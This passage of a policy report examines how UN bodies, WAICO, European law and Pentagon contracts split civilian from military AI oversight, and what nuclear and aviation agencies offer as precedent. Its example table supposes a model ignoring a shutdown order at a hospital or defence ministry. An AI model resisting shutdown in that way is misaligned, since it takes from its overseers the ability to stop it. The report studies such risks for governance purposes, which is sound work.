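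Although the meeting was limited to civilian AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in his opening remarks that the same technologies increasingly shape military affairs, and he repeated his call for international action on lethal autonomous weapons. Pax Christi International went further, arguing that the distinction between civilian and military AI is hard to sustain because the two share computing infrastructure, models and expertise, and "only the intended use differs".

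### The military resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions on military AI separately from its yearly ones on autonomous weapons. It took up military AI only in 2024, after adopting several resolutions on peaceful uses, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Its first resolution on military AI was 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored.

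That resolution reverses the panel's clause, stating that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". It applies to the whole life cycle of a military AI capability, from the stage before design through testing, purchase and use to decommissioning. It affirmed that international law applies throughout and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on subjects other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 states replied, compared with 73 when he had asked about autonomous weapons the year before, and they take this as a sign that governments have thought less about the rest of military AI.

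The United States voted for resolution 79/239 but against its 2025 successor, resolution 80/58, which China supported. Israel, North Korea, Russia and Burundi also voted against resolution 80/58, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The successor mainly produced three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Much of the discussion concerned AI that picks out targets or recommends actions to commanders. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) mentions the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants did not agree on any measures.

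The talks produced no scientific assessment because nobody had appointed scientists to write one. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, while the scientific panel reports to the Global Dialogue and briefs the full Assembly. Diplomats who wanted to combine the summary with the panel's reports would have to do so themselves.

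### One model on both tracks

In another version of the earlier example, the company sells one general-purpose model to a hospital and a defence ministry. The hospital lets the model manage its computer network, and the ministry uses it to manage military supplies. The two UN tracks would divide responsibility for the model roughly as follows.

| Event | Scientific panel | UN talks on military AI |
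|---|---|---|
| The company trains and tests the model | Covered | Covered once the ministry adopts it |
| A criminal uses it to attack the hospital | Covered | Not covered |
| An army's cyber unit uses it for the same attack | Not covered | Covered, without scientific assessment |
| A terrorist asks it for help with a pathogen | Covered | Not covered |
| A state weapons laboratory asks the same | Not covered | Covered, without scientific assessment |
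| It ignores an order to shut down at the hospital | Covered | Not covered |
| It ignores the same order at the ministry | Not covered | Covered, without scientific assessment |

Formally, every event falls under one track or the other, but the tracks differ in what they can do about it. If the hospital's staff published an account of the failed shutdown, the panel could compare it with laboratory results and warn other users. The ministry would probably keep its failure secret, and even if the story leaked, a strict reading of the panel's clause would bar it from using the information. Diplomats on the military side could discuss the leak, but they have no body able to judge whether the failure was caused by the ministry's changes or by the model that the hospital was still running.

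The cyberattack would cause a different problem, because investigators often cannot tell a criminal gang from a state in the first days, and the damage to the hospital would be the same either way. The panel would not know whether it could study the attack until investigators identified the attacker.

Governments do not strictly separate civilian and military AI discussions. Just Security reported that at the June talks on military AI, China accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. Oversight of companies is a civilian subject, but the complaint was relevant there because American forces buy from those companies.

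### WAICO

WAICO is the only one of the three that rests on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists some of the 29. Eight more states signed soon after. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and Iran. The only European signatories besides Russia are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The United States has not signed.

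Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes, of which the last is to address the risks of AI together and promote safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
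- helping countries build their own capacity;
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperating on research and open-source AI;
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work;
- working with other international organisations.

Of WAICO's functions, setting standards is the closest to the work of a safety body. None involves testing models or inspecting developers, so a company or ministry would gain nothing by relabelling its work as military. The incentive is instead to present military uses as civilian. A member's army could obtain a model or training through WAICO by having a civilian ministry ask for it, and could get open-source software without any request. Nuclear inspectors exist partly to catch this kind of diversion, but WAICO has nobody in that role.

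A Council of all member states makes the decisions. It must seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If only the 29 original signatories had ratified, 20 could hold a meeting and 14 of them could carry a decision. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. With only three members, two could meet and decide for everyone, and if one of them abstained, the other's vote would be enough. Magliveras worries that a slow start could leave the organisation little more than a bilateral arrangement.

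China has no veto under this rule, whereas in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons it asked that any mandate be reached by consensus. The difference supports the argument for a civilian-only mandate, because China accepted majority voting where its army was not involved. But China took little risk, since it designed the organisation, hosts the headquarters and has far more to offer in AI than most other members. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes those members' own technology as limited. China would take a larger risk by accepting the same rule in a body that included the United States and could order a Chinese company to stop training a model.

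Magliveras expects WAICO to matter despite its modest functions. He argues that its Council could issue binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them in the Global Dialogue. If he is right, the civilian limit could spread as each new body copies the one before it.

### The European exclusions

European law makes the same choice. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems according to their use, as the first section described. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence entirely. It lets parties choose whether to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must respect international law either way. The United States signed the convention under Biden, and China has not signed. Magliveras found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed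 and none had ratified it, so excluding defence has not yet produced a working treaty.

### What the limit bought

The main strength of the UN's version is that nearly every country takes part. Resolution 79/325 passed without a vote, the Dialogue drew 163 countries, and the panel has members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The panel's report represents broad agreement among its members, though none had to endorse every point. Scientists from rival powers agreed that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, which is a real achievement. They might not have agreed if the report had also had to judge how each country's military uses the technology.

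A civilian limit also lets a state work with both China and the West without choosing between their positions on how armies should use AI. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and will host the next REAIM summit on military AI, while Pakistan signed the agreement and endorsed the declaration from the most recent summit.

China and the United States, however, each took much the same position whether or not military AI was on the agenda. China went along with the civilian resolution, voted for the military one and attended the military talks. The United States objected to the scientific panel, voted against the military resolution and stayed away from the talks. Earlier in 2026 it had opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, again on grounds of sovereignty. It evidently objects to the UN having a say in AI, and excluding military AI does not address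 that objection. But it did let the civilian resolution through in August 2025, so the civilian-only limit may have secured some months of American tolerance.

The limit to civilian AI was also not needed to protect secrets. The panel may only review existing research, so covering military AI would not have given it access to laboratories, procurement files or weapons. Governments may have worried more about the panel's conclusions than about leaks, since a UN report criticising AI in targeting would help states that want binding rules. The United States came close to giving this reason when it warned that the military resolution could lead to global governance.

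The civilian-only limit kept the panel from studying some of the most feared subjects, though it could have studied them safely. The limit matters most for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the panel has to separate states from criminals who would use the same tools. It matters less for loss of control, because the evidence comes mostly from commercial models and the panel could report it.

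The UN text excludes AI "for military purposes", and developers declare the purpose themselves. The exclusion limits what the panel can report on, but the same clause would be much worse for an inspectorate. Inspectors would have to leave when they found a military project, and any government could send them away by declaring a military purpose, which they would have no right to question.

Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies during its review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. Before then, the second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names South Korea's ambassador as one of its co-chairs. South Korea also sponsors the military resolutions, so it is a natural candidate to propose linking the two tracks. The smallest useful change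 would let the panel assess general-purpose models regardless of who uses them, while leaving weapons and military operations to the other talks. That would bring the state laboratory and the cyber unit back within the panel's scope without asking any army for information. China could probably accept this change. It could matter to the United States only if Washington first dropped its objection to the panel's existence.

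## Commercial AI models in military service

A UN panel that could assess general-purpose models regardless of who uses them would learn most about armed forces that rely on the models companies sell to everyone. American forces rely heavily on such models. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and administrative work. The Pentagon's digital technology and AI office called this a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO, 2025).

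### What the Pentagon bought

The news site The Intercept obtained more details through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, which produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

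The companies also had to supply "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers their next models might pose. According to the contract language that The Intercept quotes, this would help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". The Pentagon could therefore learn of a dangerous new capability before any international body did.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified systems: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) objected that the department had given "virtually no details" of the terms.

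Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not on the May list, although it had been the first of these companies on the classified networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces used in Iran.

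The US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It is reasonable to infer that Claude contributed to Maven's work on Iran, since the Pentagon had not yet finished replacing the model. But the public evidence does not show which model, if any, suggested a particular target.

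### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new platform for generative AI. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without human control.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought the best current models were too unreliable to run them. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

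The Pentagon replied that the law already sets the limits and that no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Few commanders would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

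Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, and a lawful use can still be unsafe. Legislators should decide whether the government can buy Americans' browsing records, and Anthropic's view on that has no special authority. Still, a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a use it dislikes, and the government can buy elsewhere. The lawsuits concerned other actions the government took.

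Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

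Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a possible contract.

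On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during an important operation. The dissenting judge read the law as aimed at sabotage by hostile states, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

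By then the Pentagon had mostly stopped using Anthropic's models. Michael said in September that it had shifted about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off them. He also said that soldiers using Maven preferred OpenAI's newer models and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He thought the real mistake had been to depend on a single model. The dispute changed the Pentagon's suppliers but did not reduce its dependence on commercial AI.

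Supporters of a civilian-only mandate could cite the dispute as evidence that Washington would never accept limits from foreign inspectors, since it refused two from an American company. That is probably true of the current administration. But its main objection was that nobody had elected Anthropic, and that objection would be weaker against a treaty the United States had negotiated and ratified itself.

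### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI lists three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...".

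That clause forbids little on its own, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon reaches the model through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software on it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not provide. It also says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later loosening the directive would not weaken the contract's limits.

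The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract leaves it out. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and neither side has published the full contract. The document establishes that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less, but nothing public shows that it got one from OpenAI.

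### Shared training, separate safeguards

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of data, which takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its abilities. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Before release, the developer may add software that monitors for dangerous requests, and it writes a usage policy that customers must accept. The fine-tuning, monitoring software and usage policy can each differ from one customer to the next.

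The court record describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025. Software in the civilian version can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored the risk of each request. The monitor could not intervene and did not send the scores to Anthropic. Claude Gov's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic also trained the model to work with classified material, which ordinary Claude models may refuse to handle.

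Claude Gov and the civilian models probably share most of their training, because repeating a large training run for one customer would be very expensive. The court record does not establish this, though Lin described Claude Gov as "specially tailored". Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the government models went through the same safety testing as all the others.

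Civilian agencies sometimes also have legitimate uses for models with looser safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An international body that treated every low-refusal model as a weapon would therefore hamper public health work as well as armies.

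The table shows what a civilian inspector could see at each stage, assuming the mandate allowed inspections of developers but excluded military products.

| Stage | Military version | What the inspector could see |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | Probably shared with the civilian version | Computing power, data and test results |
| Fine-tuning | Can differ | The civilian version only |
| Safety software and usage policy | Differed for Claude Gov | The civilian version only |
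| Testing before military use | Done by the Pentagon and cloud companies | Nothing |
| Use on classified networks | Separate | Nothing |

Under this mandate, inspectors could no longer examine the system once fine-tuning began. A mandate covering everything a developer makes, whoever buys it, would let them examine it until delivery. In the earlier example of the hospital and the defence ministry, inspectors could then test the ministry's copy while it was still on the company's computers.

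Even the developer may be unable to see how a model is used after delivery. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model or read the Pentagon's requests. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told the appeals court that it could influence the model's operation "only prior to operational deployment". An international inspector with the same access as Anthropic would therefore not know whether an officer was using Claude for payroll or for a cyberattack.

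OpenAI's arrangement gives the developer more oversight because the company keeps running its safety software. It could in principle notice a forbidden use, and an inspector could ask the company about it. But the staff involved hold security clearances and could not legally share classified information with an outsider, so the inspector would probably learn no more.

The way commercial AI models work gives some support to the case for a civilian-only mandate. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace it. An inspector who tested a model just before delivery would therefore know what the army had received, unless the army or a contractor trained it further.

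Tests of the civilian version would also reveal a good deal about the military one. If inspectors turned off the civilian model's safeguards and found that it could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, the military copy could very likely do the same, because both would have learned the biology from the same training. The inspectors would learn much less about what the military copy refuses, since that depends on fine-tuning they had not seen. What a model can do also depends on the tools it is used with. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil did not allow staff to build agents. An army with better tools than the public has would get more out of the same model.

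The same training could also extend a civilian rule to military use. If a treaty required developers to train models never to help with biological weapons, the models would still refuse in military service, whatever the usage policy allowed. A defence ministry might resist this because of the appeals court's worry about overly constrained models. It would probably ask for the refusals to be removed, as the disputed OpenAI document suggests the Pentagon already has.

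Fixing flaws after delivery would be harder. According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that American forces depend on. If an inspector found a dangerous flaw and ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the hospital would lose its copy at once, while the ministry could keep using its own. The rule has a sensible purpose, since no army wants its software to change in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a safety body could not recall a model from the American military without Washington's consent.

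### Open-weight models and China's army

Much less evidence is available about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Information about the Pentagon's contracts comes largely from lawsuits, and the PLA has faced nothing comparable, so outsiders depend on procurement notices, patents and research papers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek.

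The tenders show what PLA units wanted to buy. They do not show that soldiers now use DeepSeek in operations, and Reuters could not confirm that companies had built all the products described. Patents are even weaker evidence, because an inventor can file one for a system that never works.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. A PLA unit can download them, run them on its own computers and retrain them without signing a contract or telling DeepSeek. An inspector therefore could not see how the models were used after publication, and DeepSeek could not help because it would not know who its users were. Any other army, including the American one, could do the same, so a rule for developers of open-weight models could work only before release.

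Western governments are especially suspicious of Chinese companies because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and since 2017 he has chaired the party commission that oversees it. The policy works largely through funding, joint research and contracts, and does not by itself oblige every AI company to give its models to the PLA. A separate 2017 law does require organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American officials often infer from the two that any Chinese company would have to help the PLA if asked. That is plausible, but it does not show that any particular company has done so.

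The US government's conduct in February 2026 weakens the contrast between China compelling companies to serve its military and the United States relying on their consent. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic but did not carry out the threat, and Anthropic challenged his other measures in court and partly won. A Chinese company would have much less chance of doing so. Still, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why an American company's civilian label deserves more trust than a Chinese company's.

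Chinese companies have also used American commercial models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies. Firms on the Pentagon's list could therefore be customers of an American developer, and the developer, not a government inspector, decided to stop them. Their use of Claude does not show that the PLA used it.

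### Systems built only for war

Many military systems were built without commercial AI models. Since 1980 the US Navy has defended ships against missiles with the Phalanx gun, which uses radar to find, track and fire at incoming targets without a person choosing each one. In 2020 a program that Heron Systems, a small American company, had trained in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights of a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By 2023 programs from a later DARPA project were flying a real, modified F-16.

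No civilian developer trains such systems, so a civilian-only body would never see them, even if it could inspect every AI company in the world. This gap matters a great deal to the law of war, but less to most of the catastrophic risks that a safety body would exist to prevent. A dogfighting program cannot help a terrorist make a pathogen or write a computer virus. Missile-warning software is an important exception, since one false alarm could start a nuclear war.

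The hardest case for a civilian-only mandate would be a government that trained its own large general-purpose model. The inspector would see none of the training, and the model could have every dangerous ability that a commercial one has. The Pentagon has good reason not to do this while companies stay ahead. Michael told reporters that he wanted several suppliers because the leading model changes every month, maybe every week. Chinese commanders have even less need to train their own models, since they can download capable ones for free. Governments would have more reason to train their own if companies stopped selling to armies, or if a treaty limited the training of commercial models but left defence ministries unrestricted.

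## How three existing agencies treat military activity

Nuclear energy, aircraft and toxic chemicals, like AI, have both civilian and military uses, and states have founded an international agency for each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for civil flights and leaves air forces almost entirely alone. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may inspect army depots as well as factories. The United States and China belong to all three, so both have accepted international rules on technologies with military uses, though the terms differ greatly between agencies.

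### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's statute requires the agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further "any military purpose". At first, the agency's safeguards covered only material and equipment that it had supplied or that states asked it to watch. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

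This resembles a civilian-only mandate because the inspectors deal with peaceful activities, but their purpose is to enforce a ban on a military use. Diverting fuel from a power plant to a bomb workshop is the violation they are looking for. Under a civilian-only mandate for AI, by contrast, a model transferred from a company to a defence ministry would leave the inspectors' jurisdiction.

IAEA inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The 25 kg counts only that isotope, so the total weight is about 27 kg for uranium enriched to 93 per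 cent and 125 kg for uranium enriched to 20 per cent. For low-enriched uranium, which most power reactors use, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, material in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors need to notice missing material sooner when it can be converted faster.

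Inspectors notice missing material mainly through bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 541 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity. But measurements are imperfect, and a plant that handles 2,000 kg a year and measures it to within half a per cent could be 10 kg out with nobody cheating. The agency therefore also relies on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits.

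Bookkeeping works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while its declared sites passed their inspections. The agency responded with a reform programme in 1993 and, in 1997, a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. When a state accepts both agreements, the agency can now conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, because such a state is not supposed to have a nuclear weapons programme that is closed to inspectors. If military activity were generally exempt, the agency could not reach that conclusion about any state.

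### Inspections in the nuclear-armed states

The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, but all five have volunteered for some. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, says in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that the aim was to ease fears that inspections would put the nuclear industries of other countries at a commercial disadvantage. The American regulator, the NRC, gives the same reason for the agreement the United States signed in 1977.

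The American agreement excludes facilities with "direct national security significance". The US government alone decides which facilities are eligible for safeguards, and it can remove a facility from the eligible list or move material to an ineligible site. According to the NRC, more than 250 of the facilities it licenses are on the list, but the IAEA has applied traditional safeguards at only some of them and later withdrew from several. Britain can also withdraw facilities or material for reasons of national security.

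The agency's findings about the five are therefore limited. For 2024 it concluded that material in the facilities it selected had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards under the agreed procedure, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. The agency could still reach this finding if a nuclear power followed that procedure to withdraw material for its armed forces.

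Outsiders learn very little about weapons from the five agreements, which were never meant to reveal them. The agreements made the treaty look fairer to countries that had renounced the bomb. The NPT can work despite weak inspections in five states because its main aim is to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Weak inspections would be a much bigger problem for an AI body, because the most advanced developers are in the United States and China. A national security exemption modeled on the American one would therefore be widest in the two countries where inspections matter most.

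The agency has a third kind of agreement that might suit AI better. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects only specified items there, such as a particular reactor, and using those items for any military purpose is a violation. The restriction applies to the items rather than the whole country. A state that exports AI chips could likewise make inspections a condition of sale, even if the buyer had a large military AI programme. Such a condition would not restrain a country that designs its own chips, as the United States does and China increasingly does.

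### The clause for submarine fuel

The nuclear system also has a military exemption that no state has yet used. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors. Because a submarine reactor is not a peaceful activity, the treaty's safeguards do not have to cover its fuel. Paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement, finished in the early 1970s, sets out what happens in such cases. It usually becomes Article 14 of a country's own agreement.

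A state that wants to use the exemption must tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must also confirm that it has not promised to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes and that the fuel will not go into weapons. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards stop and resume. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its exempt material. The agency may not ask for classified knowledge of the military activity, and its agreement does not mean that it approves of the activity.

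In September 2021 Australia told the IAEA that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS pact. It plans to have eight, which will run on weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent or more, inside sealed reactors that never need refuelling. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, describes as a loophole the clause that allows states to keep submarine fuel outside safeguards. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (2026), he warns that the submarine programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. Some of it is low-enriched and less dangerous, but every 1,000 kg at 93 per cent contains enough uranium-235 for 37 significant quantities, the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount needed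 to make one bomb.

China has campaigned against the plan since 2021. Its case appears in the chairman's summary of a workshop that its mission hosted in Vienna in April 2025, published as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025). According to the summary, AUKUS would be the first large transfer of weapons-grade uranium from nuclear powers to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. The summary also calls for all member states to help shape the first arrangement under Article 14, because it would set a precedent. Speakers at the workshop disagreed over who may interpret the article and what counts as a permitted military activity.

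They singled out a change to the agency's glossary, which used to say that any such arrangement would go to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency, for "prior approval". The 2022 edition says only that the agency will report it to the Board. The glossary has no legal force, but the change matters because a Board that only receives a report cannot refuse the arrangement.

The AUKUS partners answer that Australia is following the rules. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) records their promise that the agency will be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that no declared material has gone missing. Inspectors have already visited relevant sites in Australia and taken environmental samples. When the Article 14 arrangement is ready, the director general will send it to the Board "for appropriate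 action", which leaves open whether the Board could reject it. Talks were still going on in June 2026. China keeps requesting an agenda item that the Australian mission, in another statement to the Board, called politically motivated.

South Korea also wants nuclear submarines. The United States approved its plan in November 2025, and in September 2026 Seoul formally asked the IAEA to begin consultations under Article 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). On 18 November 2026 China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, told the agency's Board that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, and that technical talks between the agency and Seoul were not enough. The US State Department replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority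 to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards after China objects* (2026).

China's argument about precedent is strong, and Rauf, who spoke at the workshop in a personal capacity, shares much of it. He writes that the AUKUS partners first claimed they would set the standard for every later case, then narrowed the claim to their own programme after China and others objected. But China also has an obvious military interest in keeping these submarines out of the Pacific. If all member states had to agree, China could delay any arrangement indefinitely. Its own naval reactors would be unaffected, because as a recognised nuclear power it needs no exemption for them.

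Australia is also a fairly easy case. The reactors will arrive as complete welded units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or open the reactor cores, though Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse this. Brazil is building its own submarine and making its own low-enriched fuel, so material could go missing at more points. Inspectors are more cautious about South Korea because the agency reported in 2004 that the country had failed to declare experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.

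Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow several parts of Article 14, which makes the exemption temporary, requires a state to report the total amount of exempt material and ends the exemption when the material returns to civilian use. They should also settle in the text the questions Article 14 left open, especially whether the governing board can refuse an exemption. The ambiguity did no harm for decades, until a government wanted to use the clause, and by then every proposed answer helped one side. In Vienna, Beijing wants all states to scrutinise a military exemption, while Washington wants the agency's staff to handle it. If an American or Chinese defence ministry applied for an exemption for its data centres, the two governments might well swap positions.

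### Civil aviation and the duty of due regard

The 1944 Chicago Convention, which founded ICAO, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3, as the legal database PacLII reproduces it, excludes "state aircraft", meaning aircraft used in military, customs and police services. An aircraft's status depends on how it is used, regardless of who built or owns it, so an airliner that an air force hires to carry troops may become a state aircraft for the flight and a civil one again afterwards. Because the exclusion also covers customs and police, the treaty doesn't have to settle where the military ends, a question that complicates definitions of military AI in countries whose armed forces guard borders.

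The exclusion has two limits. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) bars state aircraft from entering another country's airspace without permission, and it requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own state aircraft. An air force might, for example, keep its training areas away from busy airline routes or announce missile tests in advance. The treaty does not specify what due regard requires, and ICAO audits national civil aviation authorities but not air forces.

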